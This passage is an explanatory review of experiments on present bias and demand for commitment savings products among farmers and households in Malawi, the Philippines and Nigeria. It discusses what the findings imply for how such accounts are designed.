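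None of these studies included an unexpected shock. Chance decided what happened at each stage, but participants knew every possible outcome beforehand. The results therefore show how people deal with their own inconsistent attitudes to risk, and may be a poor guide to what they would do after an event they had not considered.

The gap between planning and acting was also very short. Paid participants in Bari took 25 minutes on average to complete all 35 problems, whereas the farmers in Malawi had about seven weeks between their first choice and the revisit. It is easier to keep to a plan for a minute or two, and less can change in that time. This may be why resolute behaviour was common in some of the laboratory experiments, while 65% of the farmers revised their plans.

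### Who wants to be bound?

Present-biased planners have a reason to pay for commitment only if they foresee their own bias, so researchers have often treated demand for commitment as a sign of sophistication. Giné and colleagues describe a well-known 2006 study in which Ashraf, Karlan and Yin asked people in the Philippines hypothetical questions about money now and later, then offered them a savings account with a commitment feature. Women whose answers showed present bias were more likely to accept.

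Other evidence on demand for commitment is mixed. Halevy's review includes a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which 35% of workers took up pay schemes with a commitment, and one by Giné, Karlan and Zinman in which only 11% of people took up a savings account designed to help them stop smoking. The finding that present bias over work predicts demand for commitment agrees with the Philippine result, but the 2026 pawnshop experiment described earlier showed no such link in people's survey answers.

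Low demand for commitment products does not prove that people are naive. Giné and colleagues point out that some of these products may be badly designed, and a well-informed planner may also refuse one for fear of needing the money, like the present-biased planner in the earlier example who thinks a bill is likely.

High demand for a locked account doesn't prove sophistication either, because in many poor communities people are expected to share spare cash with relatives, and a locked account can appeal to someone with no self-control problem. This would not explain why women in the Philippines who looked present-biased were keener on the account, unless they also faced more demands on their money. A better test of sophistication would ask people to predict what they will do without a commitment, then compare the prediction with what they do.

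The design of a commitment savings account should depend on why people abandon their plans. If temptation is the reason, the account should limit their own later withdrawals. If shocks are the reason, it should let them withdraw money in an emergency. If relatives are the reason, it should keep the money out of the relatives' reach but let the owner use it freely.

Giné and colleagues found little sign that shocks or relatives drove the revisions in Malawi. They concluded that commitment might bring some people important benefits with a limited loss of flexibility, but warned against imposing it on people who do not need it, since many participants showed at most a slight present bias.

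The Nigerian results suggest that binding commitments could do more harm to households that run short of cash. Nearly half of the most constrained participants moved money forward in June although they had not looked present-biased in April. If an unexpected loss was the reason, a binding contract signed in April would have kept the money from them when they needed it. The two studies may be consistent, because the Malawian households had little income to lose at that time of year. Giné and colleagues note that income shortfalls might affect revisions at other times, such as the months after the harvest.
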